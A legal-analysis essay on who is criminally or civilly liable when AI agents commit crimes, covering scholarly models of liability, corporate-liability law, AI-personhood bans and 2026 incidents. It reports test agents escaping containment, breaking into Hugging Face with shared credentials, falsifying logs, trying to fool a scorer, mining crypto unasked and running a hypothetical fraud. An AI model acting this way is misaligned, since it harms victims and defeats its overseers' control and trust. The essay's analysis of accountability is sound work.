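In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent chooses a pyramid scheme, which pays members for recruiting others, and uses the freelance website Fiverr to hire people who register a company, set up its finances and organise meetings. Within weeks the scheme is running. The user never wanted to break the law and only finds out about the scheme afterwards. This scenario is plausible. Krook cites researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, whose agent began mining cryptocurrency during training although its task didn't call for it.

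The agent might also defraud the people who join by lying to them. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, the offence usually requires a person to make a false statement dishonestly, knowing that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intending to gain by it or cause someone a loss. The user wanted the gain, but he made no statement to the victims and didn't know the agent was making any. A charge of helping somebody else's fraud would also fail, because no other person committed one. An accomplice must also intend to help or encourage the crime and know the facts that make it one.

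His defence could fail if he told the agent to do whatever it took and not to tell him how. A jury could find that he deliberately avoided learning about the crime, which courts often treat as knowledge. If he discovers the scheme and leaves it running or keeps the proceeds, he may commit fraud or money laundering from then on.

The developer is further from the crime. It presumably knew that agents sometimes pursue a goal by illegal means, but not that this agent would tell these lies to these investors. A prosecutor might say that it should have built better safeguards, but criminal law rarely punishes a failure to act. Krook discusses an exception, *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), in which an English court upheld the conviction of a car owner who sat beside the driver and let him go dangerously fast. Krook thinks a developer isn't in that position when a customer types a prompt, which seems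 right for ordinary customers. A company that runs its own agent, watches it live and can stop it is much more like the car owner, although the owner could also see how fast the car was going.

The freelancers probably escape criminal liability as well. According to a 1950 English judgment that Krook quotes, an accomplice must at least know "the essential matters which constitute" the offence. Someone who books a hall for an investors' meeting doesn't know them. In another of Krook's examples, an agent planning a bombing hires different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find the site of a sporting event and get tickets for it. Every errand is legal, and no one who runs only one of them could guess the plan. But a user ordered that attack, so a court can convict the user. In the money-making example, none of the humans has the guilty mind that fraud requires, and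 a court can't create one by adding their contributions together.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases like this. Krook tries to measure the gap by working through five scenarios with four parties in each (user, agent, developer and hired person). He finds only one clear conviction among the 20 outcomes. Ten outcomes depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected, and in the other nine the party escapes conviction.

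Those numbers make the problem look larger than it is. Five of the nine are the agent itself. Another is a user whom the police cannot identify, which is a problem of detection. That leaves the user and the developer in the money-making example, and the developer of an agent that works in a large group of agents. Whether they can be convicted also depends on the crime charged. British consumer law has long made it an offence for a trader to run a pyramid scheme unless he took all reasonable precautions, and prosecutors do not have to prove dishonesty. If the user counts as a trader, they may not need to prove fraud.

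### Hallevy's three models

Much of the later writing starts from Gabriel Hallevy's *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). Hallevy, an Israeli law professor, set out three ways to assign guilt when an AI system carries out a crime. He calls them perpetration via another, natural and probable consequence, and direct liability.

Perpetration via another treats the AI as an innocent agent, meaning someone who carries out a crime without the required guilty mind because another person is using them. Krook retells a sixteenth-century English case in which a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and, not knowing about the poison, gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder. The same analysis can apply to an AI agent in the wife's position.

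The innocent agency model works well for prosecuting a user with a criminal purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Claude did most of the work, but that would not help the hackers in court. Calling the agent a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, leads to the same result. Innocent agency helps the prosecution mainly when a defendant argues that the agent made choices no ordinary tool could make. Hallevy, in *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, sees no real difference between a screwdriver and a robot used as a mere tool, but thinks the comparison fails for more sophisticated machines.

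But this model of liability applies only when a guilty person acts through an innocent one. In the pyramid case, the user is as innocent as the agent, and on the published facts, the same is true of the July break-in.

Hallevy's second model, natural and probable consequence, is meant for such cases. It holds a programmer or user responsible for a crime that was the natural and probable result of his conduct, even if he didn't want it. The model has two versions, which courts accept to different degrees.

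A user who tells an agent to steal a rival's customer list may find that it also wipes the rival's backups. Krook says the user would be liable for the further crime if he foresaw it as a possibility, and relies on *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen* (1985). But in *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that the 1985 rule was a mistake. In English law, foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer that an accomplice intended the further crime. Some American states still apply a natural-and-probable-consequences rule to accomplices, but others have restricted or abandoned it.

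In the other version, the user or programmer intended no crime but was negligent. Liability then depends on the offence. If an agent shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, English prosecutors could consider gross negligence manslaughter, which requires a very bad breach of a duty of care and a serious and obvious risk of death. If every patient survives, the same carelessness is neither hacking nor fraud, because those offences require more than negligence. The negligence version fits the current definitions of criminal law only for crimes that a person can commit negligently, although Hallevy's *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* presents all three models as fitting those definitions.

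Even for those crimes, it is hard to say what a careful person would have foreseen. Sabine Gless, a criminal law professor at Basel, and Alfonso Peralta Gutiérrez, a judge, call this the "negligence dilemma" in *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems* (2024). They wrote it for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries. Anyone who puts an AI system to work can foresee that it may go wrong, but not how. A court that requires foresight of the particular harm would therefore always acquit, while one that accepts a general awareness that AI can fail would always convict, which turns negligence into strict liability in practice.

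Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez reject both results. They argue that unpredictability is itself the reason for a duty of care, and, like Jack Nelson, they compare the AI to an escaped tiger. But they think strict criminal liability for everyone involved in making or using an AI system would be disproportionate, because society benefits from the technology. They suggest that states consider limiting criminal liability to people who fell below the state of the art or failed to take reasonable measures against the risks.

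Under the third model, direct liability, the AI itself is criminally responsible. In the preface to a later book, Hallevy accepts that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on machines yet, but he calls such liability an "odd consequence" that is inevitable unless the basic definitions of criminal law change.

### A test car and a shopping robot

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

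The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that the car's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it would not interfere with Uber's own system. Vasquez had spent much of the trip looking down. Investigators concluded that she was watching a television show on her phone, which her lawyers disputed. The Board named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

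In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney said there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

Negligence was enough for a homicide charge in this case, so the lack of intent does not explain why Uber was not charged. Vasquez's failure was on video and easy to describe, while Uber's was spread over decisions about software, brakes, staffing and training, which different people had made for defensible reasons. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control. A negligence offence for AI agents could put more people in that position. In OpenAI's case, the obvious candidates would be the on-call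 staff who handled the June alert, although other people had designed the test and turned off the safeguards.

In 2014 the Swiss art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik gave a program called the Random Darknet Shopper a weekly budget of $100 in bitcoin and let it buy items at random from an illegal online market. The sellers posted the goods, including a forged Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy pills, to a gallery in St Gallen, which exhibited them. In January 2015 the Swiss authorities seized the collection. The prosecutor destroyed the drugs, returned everything else and dropped the case without charging anyone, reasoning that the public interest in the questions the work raised justified exhibiting the pills.

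The artists had sent a program that bought at random into a market full of drugs. Although it picked the drugs by chance, this is a weaker example of a responsibility gap than people sometimes suggest. Under Swiss law, a person acts intentionally if he thinks a result is possible and accepts that it may happen. The prosecutor could plausibly have argued that the artists acted intentionally, but he chose not to. Krook's user, by contrast, gave an instruction that thousands of honest people might give.

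German law also recognises this wider idea of intention, which lawyers call *dolus eventualis*. Unlike an American prosecutor under the CFAA, a German one could try to prove intention by showing that managers had recognised a break-in as a real possibility and accepted it. The managers would answer that they had trusted the test environment to hold, which German law treats as negligence, not intention. That answer becomes less convincing each time an agent escapes and the company keeps the same setup.

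### When is a company itself guilty?

A company can't form an intention, so courts normally attribute a human being's guilty mind to it. In American federal courts, that person can be an employee of any rank. The Supreme Court approved corporate criminal liability in 1909, in a case against a railway. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites that case as the origin of the modern rule. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system and no employee meant it to, courts have no guilty mind to attribute to the company.

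Some courts have let prosecutors add up what different employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. Under this rule, prosecutors could combine what was known by the OpenAI team that saw agents reach the internet in May and by the staff who handled the June alert and the July server failure. Together they knew of a serious risk. But knowing of a risk isn't the same as intending to enter Hugging Face's computers, and courts have been much less willing to combine employees' states of mind into a criminal intention that none of them had individually.

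**Senior managers.** The United Kingdom has just widened the rule that makes companies liable for their senior managers' crimes. For most of the twentieth century, prosecutors who wanted to convict a company had to find an offender among the few people who represented its "directing mind and will". From December 2023, a senior manager's crime was enough, but only if it was an economic crime. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026. Dechert's *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes the change as the most significant expansion of corporate criminal liability in a generation, and lists computer misuse among the offences covered.

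Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that a senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how the organisation manages its activities, or in managing them. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) says that real influence matters more than job title, and that a company can't use a good compliance programme as a defence. The manager must have acted within her actual or apparent authority.

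If the head of testing at a London laboratory learns that an agent is inside a stranger's database and orders it to continue, she has probably committed an offence under the Computer Misuse Act. Under section 250, in force since June, the laboratory has probably committed it too. If she only approved a badly isolated test, neither she nor the laboratory is guilty of anything. Krook describes the older rule, so he understates what a British company risks when a manager is guilty. The responsibility gap he describes remains, because section 250 applies only when a human has committed a crime.

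British law has "failure to prevent" offences for bribery, tax evasion and, since September 2025, fraud. A company commits one if somebody associated with it, such as an employee or contractor, commits the underlying crime in certain circumstances and the company had no adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent it. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone in management knew. The fraud offence applies only to large organisations, and the associate must have intended to benefit the company or its clients.

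An AI agent doesn't count as an associate, because an associate has to be a person who can commit the crime. Parliament could create an equivalent offence for agents, under which a company would be guilty if an agent in its control entered someone's computer without permission and the company couldn't show that it had taken reasonable precautions. Such an offence would change the result in the hypothetical case of the Australian health supplier, if it applied to the company. The trial would be about how the company had isolated the agent, what its monitoring had detected, and how its staff had responded. The statute would have to define the agent's part by its outward acts alone, because if it required an act that "would be a crime if a person did it", the court would again have to look for the agent's intention.

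**Responsible officers.** A few American statutes let prosecutors convict an executive who neither took part in an offence nor knew of it. The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). Federal inspectors had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Its president, John Park, had delegated the problem to subordinates. He was convicted and fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so.

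The doctrine applies to public-welfare laws such as the food and drug statute, but not to the CFAA. Congress could attach it to a new duty to contain AI agents, which would give chief executives a personal reason to read incident reports. However, executives might then be prosecuted for faults they were powerless to prevent because nobody in the industry had seen them before. Park, by contrast, had received warnings about conditions in the warehouses. The Supreme Court did recognise powerlessness as a defence. The penalty can also be prison rather than a fine. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg producers after a salmonella outbreak, although the government had not shown that they knew their eggs were contaminated.

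**Corporate culture.** Under Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995, a prosecutor can prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that its culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law. For negligence, the court can consider the company's conduct as a whole, even if no individual was negligent. Evidence of negligence can include inadequate supervision or a failure to pass information to the people who needed it. These negligence rules fit a company in which one team saw the agents reach the internet and another restarted the tests.

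But the culture rules supply only the mental part of the crime. The Code attributes the physical act through an "employee, agent or officer", and a court would probably read "agent" in its ordinary legal sense, as a person. Australian prosecutors have also made little use of these provisions. A more recent Australian idea may help with the physical act. Krook draws on the law professor Elise Bant's theory of "systems intentionality", by which a company shows its state of mind in the systems it sets up, and on the High Court's decision in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). In that case, a college had removed safeguards from its enrolment process. In a passage Krook quotes, the court was willing to attribute the actions of automated processes to a company when senior people had authorised the system that produced them. This was a civil case under consumer law, and nobody yet knows whether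 a criminal court would go as far.

### Liability without a guilty human

The most radical proposal comes from *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post that followed the Hugging Face break-in. It argues that whoever deploys a model should be criminally and civilly liable for what the model does, as if they had done it themselves. If an offence requires intent, the court should ask whether the AI had it, rather than whether a human did. On this approach, OpenAI would count as having hacked Hugging Face. The proposal would turn Paul Ohm's substitution of "employee" for "agent" into a legal rule.

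The best argument for no-fault criminal liability is that a company that answers for every break-in will spend money on preventing break-ins instead of on paperwork to prove that it was careful. One commenter adds that a negligence rule punishes companies for investigating their models' dangers, because the investigation creates evidence against them. That is a weakness of negligence, but no-fault criminal liability has a similar one. Anthropic's review found break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed. Under the proposed rule, publishing that review would have amounted to a confession, and the company's lawyers would probably have advised against starting it.

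Another commenter objects that an owner whose dog bites someone should pay the medical bills, but the law should not treat him as if he had done the biting. The post's author replies that an AI is more like an employee than a dog, and that companies usually pay fines while their executives stay out of prison. Neither point quite answers the objection, because a conviction is a finding that the defendant did something wrong, and a company that took every sensible precaution has not. If the purpose is only to make the company pay, civil liability can do that. Commenters also pointed out that American prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single junior employee's misconduct, so the rule could treat an agent's employer more harshly than a human's. But a human employee could go to prison himself, and when an agent does the hacking, there is no employee to imprison.

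Krook also wants strict liability, but for more people and in fewer situations. Users and hired people would be liable without fault for commonly known risks, and developers for harm to the public and for systemic risks, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society or economy. Users who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards would commit a separate offence that requires intent. He bases his approach to developers on the regulation of chemical plants, an area where English law does convict people who were not at fault. In *Alphacell v Woodward* (1972), the House of Lords upheld a paper manufacturer's conviction after leaves and brambles clogged its pumps and dirty water overflowed into a river without its knowledge. The judges thought that rivers would get dirtier if prosecutors had to prove knowledge or negligence.

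The comparison is reasonable for a large laboratory, which profits from the danger and controls it. It is much weaker for users and freelancers. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people, carried an advertisement for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man outside a club in Barcelona. Whoever took that job could not investigate what the agent was doing, and the threat of conviction would only lead them to refuse all such work. Krook concedes that his rule for users would in practice depend on whether they could have foreseen the danger, which makes it closer to negligence. He also acknowledges that an offence of bypassing safeguards could apply to researchers who bypass them as a test.

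Mukherjee and Chang would keep the existing definitions of crimes but give courts a new kind of evidence. Their "operational agency" is a method for examining an AI system's behaviour after the event. How far the system pursued a goal stands in for intent, how far it predicted the effects of its actions stands in for foresight, and its safety features stand in for the standard of care. A court would put the findings into a diagram of causes, the "operational agency graph", and use it to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. The AI would not become a legal person, and the method is meant to reveal the human choices behind its behaviour.

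This method would help with questions of care. The agents' message board and their attempts to fool the scorer reveal a good deal about how OpenAI had trained and isolated them. It would help much less with intention, because an agent's written doubts about an attack don't show what anybody at OpenAI knew. Jurors might also wrongly infer the company's purpose from the agent's apparent purpose. Mukherjee and Chang test the method on a car collision, housing and hiring discrimination, a police alert and a price-fixing cartel. None of these resembles a hacking prosecution, which depends on the defendant's own guilty mind.

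The Council of Europe had the best chance of producing a common rule. Its crime committee was due to draft a legal instrument on criminal liability and AI by the end of 2025, and Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez wrote their paper as preparation. After 27 states had answered a questionnaire, the Council of Europe extended the deadline to the end of 2027 (*List of Decisions*, 2025). In December 2025 the working group concluded that the subject was too broad for a general instrument. It has since narrowed the work to a non-binding recommendation on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) (*List of Decisions*, 2026).

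The choice reflected the AI-related offences that states had reported, almost 80% of which involved sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, according to the Council of Europe. But somebody nearly always intends those crimes. The project no longer covers the harder question in the 2024 paper, about people who use AI in good faith and cause harm. The committee narrowed its work before the public knew about the July break-in, and as of June 2026 it had no plan to return to the question.

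The law could also punish a company for the risk it took, whatever the agent then did. Lawyers call this an endangerment offence. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* weighs such offences against the doctrine of permissible risk, which excuses people who cause harm through a socially accepted activity. The paper favours new regulation. British health and safety law already works similarly. An employer commits an offence by exposing the public to a risk of injury, even if nobody gets hurt, unless it can prove it did everything reasonably practicable to avoid the risk.

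An offence of recklessly running a dangerous agent without adequate containment would fit the 2026 incidents better than hacking does. The court would judge human decisions, such as OpenAI's decision to restart its trials after the server failure. Anthropic's failure to check an internet connection looks more like negligence, so the company would probably be acquitted under a recklessness standard. "Adequate" would be hard to define, because there is no accepted standard for containing an agent that finds new ways out. If the threat of prosecution also deters researchers from testing dangerous models, customers will be the first to discover what those models do. Legislators could reduce that danger by reserving the offence for companies that ignored a specific warning. A company that had no such warning before its agent first escaped would then face at most a civil claim.

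## Could the AI system itself be convicted?

No American court could convict an AI system today. Prosecutors can charge only a legal person, which means a human being or an entity with its own legal rights and duties, such as a company, and an AI system is neither. The CFAA applies to "whoever" commits its offences. Federal law defines that word to include companies as well as individuals, but does not mention machines. Some scholars would change the law so that a court could convict an AI system when no human is guilty, though two who worked out in detail how to do this advised against it.

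### State bans on AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out in advance the conviction of AI systems by banning AI personhood. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, an AI Frontiers commentary of 1 September 2026, lists Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee as having enacted bans by then. Idaho's 2022 ban also covers animals and the natural environment, and included AI almost as an afterthought.

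The newest of these laws, Tennessee's, says that the word "person" in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine. In the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors point to chatbots that stood for election, robots that companies appointed as chief executives, and deaths linked to AI companions. The House voted 93 to 2 in favour, and the bill became law on 28 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation.

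Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill, HB 3546, by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, LexBlog reports. On 29 June 2026, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* listed others as pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. That list may have been out of date, because it still showed Tennessee's bill as pending two months after it became law. Missouri's *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law and deny them any form of legal personhood.

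These bans change little for now, because AI systems already lacked legal personhood. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood in a later case. As state laws, the bans also cannot determine who counts as a defendant under a federal statute such as the CFAA.

### Crimes without a human culprit

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law scholars Abbott and Sarch set out the case for convicting an AI system, then reject it. They limit the argument to what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which a machine does something criminal and no identifiable person is to blame.

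Their example is a program that buys course materials for new Harvard students. The program learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, which it has delivered to student housing, and students die. The programmers and Harvard had lawful aims and took reasonable care, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the program would do, so even a charge of negligent homicide against them would fail.

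Abbott and Sarch call such a crime irreducible, because a court cannot sensibly break it down into the wrongdoing of particular people. Thousands of programmers may have contributed to the software, some long ago. Or the court may trace the cause but find only lapses too small to punish, such as a moment's inattention or a badly chosen priority. If the law made every such lapse a crime, somebody would always be guilty, but the police would have to search through the daily work of any company whose AI had caused harm, which Abbott and Sarch consider far too invasive.

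Criminal law already convicts companies, which have no minds either. Suppose a manufacturer learns from its employees that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water, and carries on as before. Its conduct shows too little regard for people the law protects, and Abbott and Sarch think legal guilt requires nothing more. An AI system could meet the same standard if its developers had made it able to consider people's interests and the law, and it then acted as though these hardly mattered. Hallevy's argument for direct liability also relies on the comparison with companies.

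A court could attribute a developer's guilty mind to an AI system, as it attributes an employee's to a company, but the prosecutor could then simply charge the developer. Supporters of the comparison need it most for Hard AI Crimes, but it is weakest there because no person has a guilty mind to attribute to the system. The same problem would arise if an AI system ran a company. Shawn Bayern, whom Abbott and Sarch cite, argues that American law already allows a limited liability company with no human members, whose affairs software could direct. Prosecutors could charge that company, because it is a legal person, but they would have no employee's intention to attribute to it.

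Punishing an AI system might still do some good. If a court could order a system deleted, which the law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey call the "robot death penalty", its owner would lose the income from it and have a reason to build the next one more carefully. A conviction could also show victims that the state takes the wrong done to them seriously. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan goes further and defends revenge against robots because it may satisfy the people they hurt. Abbott and Sarch are wary of that argument because a popular punishment can still be unjust.

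They conclude that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Legislators would have to rewrite basic rules of criminal law, and courts would need a theory of machine intention that nobody has finished. Convictions might encourage people to treat machines as members of society. Machines might also gain rights once they had duties, as companies did. Companies began with a few limited rights and won constitutional protection for their political spending in 2010. After the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personality" for robots in 2017, more than 150 experts signed a letter against it, even though the idea concerned compensation rather than crime.

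Abbott and Sarch would rather create new offences for people who design, test or operate AI systems carelessly. They also propose a "Responsible Person" for each system, with a legal duty to supervise it and criminal penalties for neglecting that duty. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. For other systems it would be the owner or, failing that, the developer and then the user. If one AI system creates another, responsibility could fall on the owner of the first. If a company owns the system, Abbott and Sarch want the Responsible Person to be a senior executive, so that the company can't appoint a junior employee to take the blame.

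Abbott and Sarch said in 2019 that no high-profile Hard AI Crime had occurred. The Hugging Face break-in is high-profile, but it probably doesn't meet their definition, because one company ran the agents and people whom a court could identify made the decisions that mattered, such as restarting the trials after the server failure. Prosecutors lack an offence that covers recklessness about a break-in, but the offences that Abbott and Sarch propose could cover it without anyone charging an agent.

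### What an agent can know and intend

Even if a legislature allowed an AI system to be charged, the prosecution would still have to prove that the system had the mental state the offence requires. Lagioia and Sartor (2019) argue in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* that some AI systems could have such a mental state.

The prohibited act is the easier element to establish, since software can buy drugs or erase a file. The mental element consists of awareness and intention. Lagioia and Sartor divide awareness into three stages: taking in facts, combining them into a picture of the situation, and predicting what will happen next. The computer Deep Blue did all three within chess when it registered where the pieces were, assessed the position and calculated its opponent's likely replies.

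They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention, which treats it as a plan that a person has committed to in light of their beliefs and desires. Some programmers have built software on this model, with separate stores for beliefs, goals and plans. If a user tells such a program to find the cheapest copy of a song within 15 minutes, it will store a belief about which seller is cheapest and a plan to buy from that seller, and an expert witness could read both.

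The agents of 2026 run on large language models, which have no such stores. The nearest equivalent is their written reasoning, but it may not reflect what drove the behaviour, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified their logs. Abbott and Sarch also start from Bratman, but they suggest a test based on conduct. A court could ask whether the system looked for ways to make a result more likely, and whether it changed its approach when an attempt failed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gathered credentials, shared them and moved from one machine to many. Under that test, they probably intended to get in. They would therefore be closer to the state of mind the CFAA requires than anyone at OpenAI is on the published facts.

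Even if nobody prosecutes an AI system, its state of mind could matter for deciding how to fix it. Lagioia and Sartor compare two medical robots. One gives a patient a standard drug, and he dies of an allergy that the robot had no information about. The other has a record of the allergy and gives the drug in order to kill him, perhaps to save the cost of treatment. The first robot needs better information or a narrower job. The second needs a safeguard against adopting such a plan, and more information would make it more dangerous.

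But a defendant who acts intentionally may still not be responsible, as the insanity defence shows. Responsibility also requires the ability to recognise and respond to reasons for and against an act. Anthropic's tests give mixed evidence on whether AI models have this ability, since one model stopped when it concluded that its target was real and another carried on.

In *Robot Criminals* (2019), Ying Hu argues that a robot could be criminally liable if it meets three conditions, which Abbott and Sarch quote. It must be able to make nontrivial moral decisions, communicate them to humans, and act without immediate human supervision. Hu compares the algorithms behind such decisions to a company's internal decision-making structure, and treats an act that follows from those algorithms as intentional. Today's agents clearly meet the third condition, and arguably meet the second if their written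 reasoning is reliable enough to count. The first is much harder to judge. An agent that writes "arguably unauthorized" and then joins the attack may have made a moral decision, or it may only have produced the kind of sentence that people write before making one. Hu thinks sophisticated robots could be genuine moral agents, while Abbott and Sarch claim only that the law could treat them as guilty.

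### Objections to punishing a machine

Abbott and Sarch argue that legislators could create strict liability offences that only AI systems can commit. Strict criminal liability is unfair to people who did nothing wrong, but they argue that a system with no feelings or interests cannot suffer that injustice. Many people will feel that a machine cannot deserve punishment for the same reason, that it feels nothing. Abbott and Sarch also admit that convictions without fault might weaken the public meaning of a conviction. This seems a serious problem for their case, since a conviction that expresses no blame does little for the victims.

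An AI system also owns nothing that a court could take as a fine, though a judge might cut off a lawbreaking system's access to computing power. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whom AI Frontiers cites, suggest letting advanced systems own property and make contracts, partly so that the law can hold them to account. AI Frontiers acknowledges that property could also help a dangerous agent gain power. Abbott and Sarch mention a fund that someone would have to set up before operating the system. The money would presumably come from the company behind the system, which a court could fine directly.

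The philosopher Peter Asaro doubts that punishment could deter machines. He argues that deterrence works only on someone who can see that their own choice resembles one for which someone else was punished. Abbott and Sarch accept that present systems probably do not respond to punishment, and rely instead on its effect on the systems' owners. AI Frontiers, however, argues that an agent might be influenced by the threat of losing the money or computing power it needs to pursue its goals, even if it isn't conscious. Nobody has shown that this works. An agent that stops running when a test ends has nothing to lose afterwards, and one that did respond to penalties might learn to hide the evidence instead of obeying the law.

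The most practical worry is that companies would use a convicted AI system to shield themselves from liability. One legal person can own another, as a parent company owns a subsidiary. In Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, a legal expert explains that liability does not always pass up to the parent company, and that this depends partly on whether the subsidiary's activities were within the parent's expectations. If courts applied the same standard to AI systems, a developer whose agent escaped would have the obvious defence that it had expected the agent to stay in the test environment.

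Supporters of AI personhood can reply that two defendants may be guilty of the same crime, as a company and its employee often are. Legislators could also write the law so that convicting the system never excuses the company. That would deal with the formal problem, but prosecutors would still choose whom to pursue. After the Uber crash in Tempe, they charged the safety driver and not the company. If they could charge the AI system, they might be even less inclined to pursue the company.

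### Which agent would stand trial?

The prosecutor would have to name the defendant before any trial. For the July attack, that could be a model, a single running agent (an "instance") or the whole group of agents.

A model is at least easy to identify, because it is a fixed set of trained parameters. But OpenAI's customers were also using GPT-5.6 Sol, so deleting it would have penalised people who had nothing to do with the attack. Deletion might also punish the wrong thing, because hundreds of agents in the same tests stayed out of the attack, and any that ran on the same model as an attacker had the same parameters. A court could instead order OpenAI to retrain the model, but it would then have to decide whether the new version was still the convicted defendant.

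A running instance is more like an individual offender, because it has a record of its own actions. For example, one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and others used them. But an instance usually lasts only as long as its task, so if the developer has ended the run, only a transcript is left and there is no defendant to try. If the instance has copied itself, there may be several possible defendants. In the invented Australian case, two copies of the agent remain on strangers' machines. A human twin isn't guilty of his brother's crime, but each copy may have the same parameters and the same record of the break-in as the original. If the conviction is meant to prevent further crimes, the court would need to stop both copies, even if it convicted only one.

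The July events may be best described as the work of a group, since the agents did much of the damage by sharing what they found. Campedelli (2025) argues in *A Criminology of Machines* that criminologists should study how AI agents interact instead of seeing AI only as a tool people use. Agents that learn from one another and coordinate can together behave in ways that nobody programmed and that are hard to detect or explain, so examining each agent separately could miss the cause.

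This is a good reason to investigate the group, but it doesn't make the group a workable defendant. A company has directors, a bank account and an entry in a public register, while OpenAI's agents had an improvised message board and no formal marker of who belonged to the group. A court would therefore have no rule for deciding whether the agents that reused the leftover access keys on 19 July were members. A conspiracy charge would not help, because conspiracy requires an agreement between persons.

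Campedelli's distinction between deviant, unlawful and criminal behaviour is more useful for prevention. Deviant behaviour departs from what people expect of the system but doesn't necessarily break a rule. Unlawful behaviour breaks a legal rule, and criminal behaviour, such as an unauthorised intrusion, breaks the criminal law. When OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board in late May, they were seeing deviant behaviour. Campedelli notes that such behaviour may reveal a weakness before it leads to a crime. The people who could have acted on that warning worked for OpenAI, which already has a legal identity and keeps it after a test ends.

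### Duties without personhood

In a separate proposal, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors introduced "law-following AI" in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. They would give AI agents legal duties without giving them rights or making them legal persons, and the proposal does not depend on convicting a machine. The legal research organisation LawAI describes the aim in its *Annual Report 2025* as systems "architecturally constrained to refuse illegal actions". LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, has recommended that the European Parliament require AI systems to be law-following.

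Whether having a legal duty makes an AI agent a person depends on the definition of "person". Lagioia and Sartor describe a "thin" kind of legal personhood, which an entity has if even one legal rule gives it a right or a duty. In that sense a law-following agent would be a person, though it could not own property, vote or sue. Tennessee's ban would probably not prevent a law imposing duties on AI agents, because legislators could address it to "AI systems" without using the word "person". Missouri's bill might be a greater obstacle because it rules out any form of legal personhood.

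The proposal would affect humans mainly before any harm occurred. If developers had to build agents that refuse to commit crimes, a developer could break the law by releasing one that didn't, and a court could judge that failure without asking what the agent intended. A user who told an agent to break into a bank should get a refusal. The proposal could also help courts hold a company responsible for its agent, as they hold an employer responsible for an employee's wrong. That comparison is difficult now because an employee who breaks into a computer breaches his own legal duty, and an AI agent currently has no such duty. A legislature would still have to make the company liable for the agent's breach and decide whether that liability is criminal or only civil.

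It is uncertain whether AI systems can be built to follow the law reliably. Abbott and Sarch note that it is fairly easy to program a car never to run a red light, but much harder to make it allow for emergencies that nobody has listed. Language models can read a law and discuss how it applies, but some of the agents in the July attack recognised the legal problem and went ahead anyway. Training them to refuse reliably would have helped more than improving their understanding of hacking law.

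The incidents of 2026 might have happened even if the models had reliably refused to break the law. Anthropic had described a simulation to its models in which attacking the target would have been lawful. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for its tests. These escapes began during testing, and an agent will have no duty to obey the law during a test if its developer may switch off that duty too.

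## Who has to compensate the victims?

An AI company whose agent breaks into someone's computers will probably have to pay for the damage if the victim can prove the company was careless. As of November 2026, neither American nor English law generally made a company pay just because its agent had broken in.

Carelessness is much easier to prove than a crime. The standard of proof is lower, and the victim doesn't have to show what any employee intended, so a company can lose even if it never imagined the break-in.

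A claim by Hugging Face would have been the obvious test, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action for now, according to The Straits Times. Others have since sued OpenAI.

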